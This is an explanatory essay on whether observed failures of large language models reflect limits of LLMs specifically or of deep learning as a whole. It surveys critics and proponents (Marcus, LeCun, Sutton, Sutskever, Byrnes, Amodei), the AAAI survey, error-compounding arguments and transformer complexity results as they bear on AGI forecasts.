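# The limits of large language models, the limits of deep learning, and what the difference means for AGI forecasts

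## What is the difference between a large language model and deep learning?

Deep learning is a method of making software by training a neural network with many layers. A computer adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time until the network makes few errors on some task. A large language model (LLM) is one kind of deep learning system. It is a very large network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Other deep learning systems play Go, predict the shapes of proteins or generate pictures, and most of them cannot write text.

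The distinction matters in debates about how soon anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. When LLMs do something badly, the fault could lie in language models alone or in deep learning, the method that produced them. A fault in deep learning would be a much bigger obstacle to building AGI soon. People often conclude from LLMs' failures that AGI must be a long way off without establishing which kind of fault is responsible, though they may still be right.

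AGI forecasts also depend on how the forecaster defines AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted the report, and researchers checked and revised it. The report cites an expert survey with median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

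### What goes into a language model

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with a number called a weight on every connection between them. Data enters at the first layer, and each layer passes a transformed version to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a network for pictures, in which the early layers might detect edges and the deeper ones combine edges into faces. Programmers don't write these detectors, which arise through a process called gradient descent. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Any system with layers trained by gradient descent counts as deep learning. Deep Blue, the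 computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not count, because its engineers specified largely by hand what makes a position good.

An LLM has both, plus a good deal that its developers could have chosen differently.

Developers of large language models nearly always use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention then lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones, so "river" can affect how the model represents "bank" twenty words later.

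They also chose the training task, next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, and gradient descent raises the probability of the token that did come. The error measure is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. For a text of N tokens, in notation close to that of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026):

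loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This quantity is commonly called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.5. Giving "chocolate" a higher probability would lower this average.

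The training data is a vast amount of text from across the internet, most of it written by people. Many models now also train on images and sound. Training on this material is called pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

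Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and is adjusted to make the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check of the result.

Developers also choose whether a model writes a chain of thought and what software surrounds it. A chain of thought is intermediate text that gives the model more computation per problem before it answers, and many models now write one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints a riddle about a thing that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied immediately answered "sugar cube", while one with a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling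 on a coffee bean. The surrounding software, called a harness or scaffolding, is ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. Raschka summarizes the stages this way: pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. People dispute whether a system with so much added is still a language model, but its core is a deep network either way.

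### Deep networks without those parts

For every choice above there is a deep learning system that does without it.

| Choice in an LLM | A deep learning system without it | What that system has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017 | Convolutional layers, which look for local patterns on the board |
| Next-token prediction | Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Training to remove noise from pictures |
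| Human text as data | AlphaFold 3, a predictor of molecular structures | Sequences and structures of proteins and other molecules |
| Post-training | GPT-3, as OpenAI first offered it in 2020 | Pre-training alone |
| Chain of thought and harness | An ordinary image classifier | One pass through the network, straight to an answer |

AlphaGo Zero differs most from an LLM. It processed no language and learned by RL from games against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. Its search procedure, which used the network's evaluations to look ahead, was something like a harness. Other systems differ less. Evo 2, a model of DNA, is still trained on next-token prediction, but on the letters of genomes instead of text. The parts of an LLM can therefore be changed separately, so a researcher who suspects that one of them causes a limit can look for a system that changes that part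 and little else.

LLaDA, a family of text diffusion models, comes close to such a test for next-token prediction. It learns from human text, and Raschka notes in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that its 8-billion-weight version uses the Llama 3 transformer design without the restriction that each position sees only earlier ones. In training, the computer masks a random share of the tokens and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts from a sequence of masks and fills it in over several rounds, as *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-weight model, trained from scratch, performed about as well as next-token models of similar size. Diffusion models trained from scratch still trailed the best next-token models at that time, but they rarely exceeded 8 billion weights, while the best next-token models had tens or hundreds of billions. The comparison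 therefore doesn't show which training task is better at full scale.

LLaDA also differs less from ordinary LLMs than it seems to. *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) treats restoring masked tokens as a more general version of predicting the next one. If LLaDA shared some weakness with ordinary LLMs, that would suggest that left-to-right prediction is not the cause, but imitating human text still could be.

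Although the standard parts are optional, developers mostly keep them because they have worked best so far. Attention, for example, compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Several Chinese developers have tried substitutes that need less computation. Qwen3-Next replaces standard attention in three of every four layers with a running memory of fixed size. MiniMax used a substitute in one model, but Raschka reports that it returned to standard attention in the next because the substitute had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

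### What the failure of a language model shows

LLMs are one of many kinds of deep learning system. Anything an LLM can do is therefore possible with deep learning, but a task that LLMs cannot do might still be possible for another kind of deep network.

In practice, the evidence that "LLMs cannot" do something is that certain models failed a certain test on a certain date. Concluding that all LLMs have this limit requires a further argument, which may turn out to be wrong when the next, larger model is tested. Extending the limit from LLMs to all of deep learning requires another argument.

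Finding the same failure in deep networks quite unlike LLMs would help a great deal to show that it is a limit of deep learning and not only of LLMs. If Go programs, image classifiers and protein models all go wrong in the same way, the cause is probably something they have in common, and they are not all trained to predict the next token of human text. Late in 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote that an Apple paper had confirmed that LLMs, even with "reasoning", still cannot handle distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. He called this the core weakness of neural networks, one he had written about for nearly 30 years. The Apple paper tested language models, so it cannot by itself show that other neural networks share the weakness. Older evidence might, since there were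 no LLMs to study for most of those 30 years. Even a failure that all these networks share might not come from gradient descent, because they may have other things in common, such as weights that nobody updates after release.

An argument about deep learning in general has premises that mention only layered networks and gradient descent. A quick check is to replace the LLM with AlphaGo Zero and see whether the argument still makes sense. "It can only recombine what people have written" no longer does, because AlphaGo Zero didn't learn from human writing. "It needs far more practice than a person does" still applies, since AlphaGo Zero played millions of games. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a claim that is harder to classify, that deep learning systems permanently stop learning once their training phase ends. This is as true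 of the usual Go program as of the usual chatbot. But gradient descent can continue after release, so the claim describes a limit of deep learning only with a further premise, for example that new training would wipe out old skills.

It is hard to prove that deep learning cannot acquire a particular skill. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, so arguing that no network could represent the skill is little use. The argument has to be that gradient descent would not find the right weights with any amount of data and computing power that people could realistically supply. That is usually a matter of degree, and better training methods can weaken the argument.

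Some failures come from the harness or the test rather than from the limits of LLMs or deep learning. A badly written harness can lose a file that the model needed, and a test can omit information that any learner, human or machine, would need to find the answer.

Enthusiasts make the opposite error. When a deep network without the faults of LLMs does something remarkable, they take this as evidence that deep learning leads to AGI. AlphaGo Zero, for example, reached superhuman strength without any human games to imitate. But it could play millions of practice games only because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate it perfectly. A lawyer's or a nurse's work has none of these features. Also, even if every task could be learned by some deep network, it would not follow that a single network could learn all of them, or nearly all, as AGI requires. A Go program, a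 protein model and an image generator are evidence only that some deep network can learn each of those three tasks.

### Scaling, and the three questions it raises

Scaling a model means training a larger one on more data with more computing power ("compute"). Researchers who did this at many sizes found that the error falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Each doubling of an input such as compute lowers the error by about the same fraction. The error therefore keeps falling, but each further reduction by that fraction takes twice as much additional compute as the one before.

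The formula predicts an LLM's log-perplexity, but not which abilities will appear at a given level. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. It also notes that chain of thought does not change log-perplexity, despite a drastic gain in capabilities. The measure therefore tracks pre-training and misses much of what developers add afterwards. It also exists only for models that assign probabilities to tokens. AlphaGo Zero has no log-perplexity on text, so a flat curve for LLMs would not be direct evidence about networks of its kind.

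Sarma and colleagues separate two questions that arguments about AGI tend to run together: whether scaling will keep delivering gains, and whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. Log-perplexity could fall for another decade without some necessary ability ever appearing. If scaling isn't enough, the limit could lie in LLMs or in deep learning as a whole. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* separates these possibilities with a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. If AGI needs something new, how much of their current work developers could keep depends on where its branch splits from the one that led to LLMs. A split after 2017 would let them keep most of it, while one before 2010 would send them back to the foundations.

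There are three questions: whether a limit applies only to LLMs or to deep learning as a whole, whether scaling has stopped producing improvements, and when AGI might arrive. Answers to the first two affect estimates of the date but don't determine it. If LLMs do stop short of AGI and some other deep network could go further, researchers might find that network in two years or in forty, and they might already have a small version of it running.

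## Who extends the failings of language models to all of deep learning, and who does not?

People who doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI disagree about what is wrong with LLMs. Gary Marcus thinks all deep learning needs to be combined with symbolic AI, an older approach. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, who all helped create modern AI, want something better than an LLM but still expect it to learn using a neural network. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a new learning algorithm closer to the brain's. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, think present methods are enough, or nearly enough, to reach AGI.

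### Marcus's case against deep learning alone

Marcus's doubts about deep learning predate LLMs. In January 2018, five months before OpenAI released its first GPT model, he wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that he had anticipated this in 2012. He repeated the warning in March 2022 in a Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which he says is the most ridiculed essay he has written.

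The essay criticizes GPT-3, but much of the evidence comes from driving and image recognition. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. A Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. One image classifier called an apple an iPod because a piece of paper in front of the apple read "iPod". Another mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow.

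Marcus argues that these failures share a cause, which is that deep networks cope badly with distribution shift. He contrasts them with symbol manipulation, the method of ordinary software, which applies explicit operations to variables. A program that computes x = y + 2 gives 14 when y is 12, and is just as reliable for a value of y nobody has tried, because the procedure doesn't depend on similarity to earlier cases. A network that has learned the same relation from examples only approximates it, and the approximation may fail for values far from those examples. The argument doesn't depend on text or next-token prediction, so if it is sound, it applies to AlphaGo Zero as much as to ChatGPT. Marcus therefore argues for the wider claim directly rather than generalizing from the failings of chatbots.

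The list of blunders is out of date. Today's chatbots have no trouble with the fruit juice example, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, although they keep to mapped areas and have remote staff to help them. Direct comparisons between methods are more useful evidence. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, teams entered programs to play a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so memorized sequences of moves are little use. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one, and no LLM was involved. However, the symbolic program's developers could build in their own knowledge of NetHack, while a network trained by playing had to discover the game for itself. The result shows which approach worked better in one contest, but it does not establish a limit on deep learning.

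Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* compares how much data a pure neural network and a hybrid system need to learn the same task. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a hybrid that uses a neural network to recognize objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while her hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. This supports Marcus's view that symbols help. But the pure network also reaches 99% with enough examples, so its limitation on this task is the amount of data it needs.

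### What counts as "alone"

In 2022 Marcus concluded that the best way forward was "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone (nor symbols alone)". How much this excludes depends on what counts as deep learning "alone". In his Nautilus essay, he counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as a hybrid because its networks worked with tree search, a symbolic look-ahead procedure. He also counts AlphaFold 2, because its designers built in ways of representing the physical structure of molecules. Most people would cite both as successes of deep learning. By Marcus's standard, AlphaGo Zero is also a hybrid, since it used tree search.

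His later examples stretch the category further. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a post from early 2025, Marcus counted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as partly neurosymbolic, meaning a combination of neural networks and symbols, because its developers used a rule-based system to check some of its answers and reward the correct ones. Those rules operate during training, and the finished model is still a neural network. In an interview of November 2026, described in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that AI companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023. He accuses them of hiding it out of pride and because a simple story raises money more easily. He means the harness, so on this view a coding assistant such as Claude Code is already neurosymbolic.

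Marcus can fairly answer that he asked for hybrids when others promised that bigger networks would be enough, and that developers then built hybrids. But the more things count as a hybrid, the less his wider claim about deep learning implies about when AGI might arrive. If an LLM with a harness reached AGI in 2029, Marcus could fairly say that deep learning alone had failed to do it, although the developers would not have had to give anything up. Even a network that learned to manipulate symbols internally might not refute him. He recalls a workshop where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a mechanism that looked to Marcus like a symbolic data structure made out of neurons. Marcus considered this an unintended confirmation of his view.

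The claim would be falsifiable if it said that people must design the symbolic part because gradient descent won't find it. Marcus is less definite. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) quotes what he wrote about the Apple paper in 2025, that "LLMs are just one form of deep learning" and that other forms may eventually thrive, especially those that work better with symbols. So he distinguishes LLMs from deep learning as a whole and leaves room for deep networks in future systems.

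The same post reports a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The researchers compared vision-language-action models, which are relatives of LLMs that control robots, with a hybrid system that included a symbolic planner. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time and the others never succeeded. The hybrid also used about a hundredth of the energy. The gaps are large, but a puzzle with a few exact rules suits a planner unusually well, and the models that did worse are related to LLMs. The experiment therefore adds more to the case against LLMs than to the case against deep learning.

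Marcus's other recent writing still criticizes more than LLMs. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus find persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in "deep and large models" generally. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write mainly about LLMs, and argue that success on benchmarks reflects increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation and is not evidence of general intelligence. Every network trained by gradient descent is a statistical approximation in this sense, so the argument would count against all of them unless some approximations are good enough to amount to intelligence, as the argument's opponents believe.

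### Critics who would keep the neural network

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has said for years that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that small errors build up as a model writes one token after another. But the alternative he has proposed since 2022, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is also a deep network trained by gradient descent. It learns by predicting a compressed description of a hidden or future part of, say, a video, instead of every pixel. If LeCun is right, developers will have to replace next-token prediction and perhaps much of the training data, but they can keep their chips, their optimization methods and most of their knowledge of how to train large networks.

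He also rejects Marcus's remedy. Scientific American reports his view that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with neural-network learning. The usual technical reason is that gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a rule that is either applied or not can't be adjusted gradually. Engineers can get around this by letting a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, or by keeping the symbolic part outside the network so that gradient descent doesn't have to adjust it.

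Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is even further from Marcus on this point. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their systems and repeatedly lose to general methods that exploit more computing power. Enthusiasts for scaling often quote it, but Sutton thinks LLMs are the wrong route because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. He told *Nature* that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He thinks LLMs already contain too much that came from people, while Marcus wants developers to put in more.

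Sutton and Marcus disagree less about AlphaGo than it may seem, and both can cite it in support of their views. Sutton recommends search and learning as general methods, and Marcus counts AlphaGo's tree search as symbolic. They mainly disagree about how much human knowledge designers should build into a system.

Sutton does not fit neatly among those who blame only LLMs, either. A 2024 *Nature* paper he co-wrote found that networks trained by standard methods gradually lose the ability to learn new things. That is a criticism of deep learning as people now practise it, though the paper proposed changing the training algorithm rather than returning to hand-written rules.

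Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a more cautious version of the criticism in November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He did not believe that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what the models can do. He said their basic problem was that they generalize dramatically worse than people. He indicated that he had ideas about the missing principle but would not discuss them. He criticized current models and how developers train them, but did not suggest abandoning neural networks. He thought that a system able to learn as well as a person might be five to twenty years away.

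François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, is harder to place. He favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it was given, then runs that program on new cases. There are too many possible programs to try them all, so a deep network suggests which ones look promising. This combination was the research plan of Ndea, the company he co-founded in 2025. Chollet therefore agrees with Marcus that deep learning needs to be combined with another method, and in 2018 Marcus cited him as one of the leading figures who had begun to imply that deep learning was nearing a limit. But in Chollet's plan the computer finds the programs, which makes it more acceptable to someone with Sutton's views than rules written by experts.

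Chollet has also changed his mind about what models built on LLMs can do. In December 2024 he wrote that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He guessed that it was searching through possible chains of thought, which he regarded as a kind of program search in ordinary language. If he guessed right, further training and more computation per problem can give a language model at least some of the program search he thought deep learning lacked.

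### Byrnes and a more brain-like algorithm

Byrnes agrees that LLMs will not scale to AGI, but he looks to neuroscience for an approach that will. In his writing on "brain-like AGI", he notes that a human brain learns an enormous range of skills within one lifetime, including some that evolution could not have prepared it for, such as building rockets. He infers that the brain contains a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm, and that researchers could discover it. He expects it to be a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning that no one has invented yet. In such a system, one part chooses actions, another estimates how well things are going, and a learned model of the world predicts the likely results of an action before the system takes it.

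Nobody yet knows enough about Byrnes's algorithm to say whether it would count as deep learning. It might be a deep network, as today's actor-critic systems usually are, but it might adjust its connections by some rule other than gradient descent. Byrnes thinks the important question is whether a system can keep working things out and building on what it has learned, as people do over years. He thinks LLMs rely heavily on understanding that people have already written down.

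Byrnes thinks LLMs are a dead end but still worries that AGI could arrive soon, because the next approach could start in a small research group that few people are watching. He thinks the algorithm might appear within years and might need much less computing power than LLMs do. The weak point in his case is the inference from the brain to a simple algorithm. The brain is proof that some physical system can learn this way, but not that the method is simple or that anyone is close to finding it.

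### Those who think present methods are nearly enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, formulated a hypothesis in 2017 that he revisited on Patel's podcast in February 2026. According to Infobae, it holds that ingenuity and new methods "don't matter much" compared with computing power, data and the length of training. The hypothesis predates GPT-1 and concerns the training of neural networks in general, so it could be true even if LLMs turned out to be the wrong kind of network. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is more specific, and more hedged than its reputation. He expected powerful AI to be "likely similar to today's LLM's in form", but allowed for a different architecture, several interacting models or different training.

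Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. Given OpenAI's products, he may well have meant LLMs, but his wording, too, covered deep learning more broadly, so a future system of the kind LeCun proposes could also make the prediction true.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further. He said the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and that he expected to reach it within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He described a new pre-training run as the product of about two years of research, and said that better pre-training makes every later step easier. By AGI he meant a system that could do almost any intellectual task a person does with a computer, though its abilities would remain uneven. This definition is narrower than that of Marcus and his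 co-authors, who require flexibility in unfamiliar situations. Part of the disagreement about whether LLMs are enough for AGI therefore comes from different definitions of AGI.

### How one claim turns into another

The best-known number in this debate comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. According to the accompanying report, which 24 researchers prepared for the society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That wording mentions neither language models nor deep learning. The report, as quoted in an article reposted by Machine Learning Times, interprets the answers as suggesting doubts about "current machine learning paradigms". This goes beyond the question, because someone could doubt that making current systems bigger will suffice and still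 expect better training methods to produce AGI within the same paradigm.

The survey's sample is another reason for caution. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, of whom about 20% were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, 36% those on AI perception versus reality, and 31% those on robots and embodiment. If turnout for the AGI questions fell in this range, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people. They answered no later than March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. Symbolic AI has also long had a strong presence in the society, so its members may favor hybrids more than the field as a whole does.

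Journalists and bloggers have nevertheless turned the 76% into a finding about LLMs. The Decoder's headline is *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, although the article correctly refers to existing AI systems. One blogger summarizes the result as a belief that LLMs won't scale to AGI, while admitting that the question covered all current approaches. The shorthand has some basis, since LLMs are the most prominent current approach and anyone who thinks that scaling all current approaches will fail presumably thinks the same about scaling LLMs. But it omits that the respondents did not exempt the alternatives, so a reader of the headline could conclude that three quarters of researchers agree with LeCun.

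Other answers suggest that many of them are closer to Marcus. When the society asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, the vast majority said no, according to Scientific American. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. That is about 160 people, or a third of the full sample. It is also unclear what they were estimating, since the percentage might refer to lines of code, computing power or how much of the problem each part solves. Still, unlike the 76%, these answers are direct evidence of doubt about deep learning alone.

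The opposite error is to blame deep learning for a failure of LLMs. In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, Brodsky quotes Francesca Rossi, who was the society's president and led the report. Rossi observes that some models solve mathematics problems at Olympiad gold-medal level yet fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do, and she calls this inconsistency "a clear limitation of current deep learning approaches". These models are LLMs, and their mistakes might come from gradient descent, but they might also come from how the software splits numbers into tokens, or from training on text in which people seldom write out every step of a sum. The arithmetic failures therefore don't establish a limitation of deep learning in general, though Rossi may have other good grounds for that conclusion.

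Marcus has an independent argument about deep learning, but in retrospect he sometimes blurs it with his claim about LLMs. When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM mentioned diminishing returns from LLMs, he replied that he had coined the phrase in his 2022 essay on deep learning. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* he wrote that a key claim of that essay was that "pure scaling of LLMs" would not lead to AGI, and that recent events had vindicated it. The essay did make this claim, and it warned that OpenAI's scaling laws for language models might not hold forever. But its title and its remedy concerned deep learning as a whole, and slower progress from larger LLMs cannot vindicate that broader argument. JEPA, Sutton's agents that learn from experience and Sutskever's current work could all succeed even after LLMs had stopped improving.

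## Which limits come from the way language models are built?

Engineers can trace several well-known failures of LLMs to specific parts of the design. An LLM writes one token at a time, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, learns from text in one direction and receives chunks of words instead of letters. Developers can change any of these features and see whether the failure goes away. People who blame the architecture often skip this check. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) calls the limits of token prediction "architectural, not parametric", meaning that a bigger model of the same kind would still have them, but it asserts this in its introduction without testing it.

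### Errors that build up

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs concerns writing one token at a time. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he supposes that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

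The algebra is right, but the result depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still using the argument in September 2025, and by then his slides stated the independence assumption.

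Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as one. By LeCun's definition, an answer that has left the set of correct answers can't return to it, so a slip that the model later corrects, as in "17 × 6 = 92, no, 102", is not an error. The relevant e is therefore the rate of fatal errors, and nobody has shown that this is anywhere near 1%. For a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens to succeed half the time, e would have to be about 0.007%. Reasoning models do solve hard problems with chains of that length, so their rate of fatal errors on those problems must be very low.

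*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more precise version. It measures the distance between the model's output and a reference text, and assumes that later tokens never reduce that distance. This suits a task like transcription, where every wrong word counts, but not a chain of thought, where only the final answer counts.

The result changes if the model can recover from its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of returning. As the text gets longer, the share of time the model spends on the right track settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that allows recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's, but reports no results.

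Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested two of the assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When the models had to answer immediately, even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The error rate also rose as the task went on. Planting wrong totals in the history made new mistakes more likely, in larger models as well. So the errors were not independent, and the chance of finishing without a mistake fell faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

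Versions of Qwen3 that write a chain of thought did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that removing old chains of thought from the history may have helped. Neither change requires giving up next-token prediction.

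Language models still don't reliably recover from their mistakes. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 chains of thought that a smaller Qwen3 model generated for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Chains with an isolated early correction often reached the right answer. Chains that ended in a wrong answer more often contained serious corrections that continued and clustered late in the chain.

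The error rate may also vary from token to token. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend much on distant context, while grammar and the preceding words nearly determine the rest. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carried a 1% risk of error and the others carried none, the answer would be right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 carried that risk. Accuracy would still fall exponentially with length unless the number of risky tokens grew more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they combined other people's findings and did not fit their model to data.

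A harness can also correct errors from outside. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They note that models working alone go wrong after a few hundred steps at most. Their system asks for one move at a time, shows the model only what it needs for that move, and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the probability that the vote picks the right move is

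pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p = 0.99, the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. The real system completed every move correctly, using relatively small models without long reasoning. But the researchers had already divided the task into tiny steps, each with one right answer, and few jobs come in that form.

LeCun's formula can also support optimism about LLMs. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues point out that a small improvement on short tasks can let a model complete much longer ones.

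The problem also occurs outside text. Researchers call it exposure bias. A system learns from other people's correct sequences but, in use, has to continue from its own imperfect ones. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses mathematics from imitation learning, where a car trained only to copy good drivers may fail to recover once it has drifted towards the kerb. The total error grows at best in proportion to the length of the sequence and at worst with its square. LeCun's proposed alternative would also apply a learned world model repeatedly to its own predictions, so errors could build up there too. Such a system could replan when it received new observations, but an LLM can also do this if its harness runs its code and returns the error message.

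### A fixed number of layers

LeCun also objects that an LLM does the same amount of computation for every token. In a model with 80 layers, each token passes through all 80, whether the question is easy or impossible to answer.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this objection precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a transformer with realistic numerical precision, answering in one pass, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits made of layers of simple gates can solve, where a gate might, for example, take any number of inputs and output 1 if more than half of them are on. A circuit for longer inputs can have more gates in each layer, within limits, but the number of layers must stay the same.

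TC⁰ includes the multiplication of long numbers, but it probably excludes problems that require a long series of steps, each depending on the result of the last. Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. A person can find the final order by making one swap at a time. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. A model with 80 layers might still manage a short list.

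A chain of thought removes much of this restriction, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. The model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer with a small adjustment to the standard design can solve problems like the one with the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical algorithms. These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

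Sinha and colleagues measured how much the extra text helps. They asked models to add up several dictionary entries in a single turn and recorded the longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, could add no more than six numbers. Among 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

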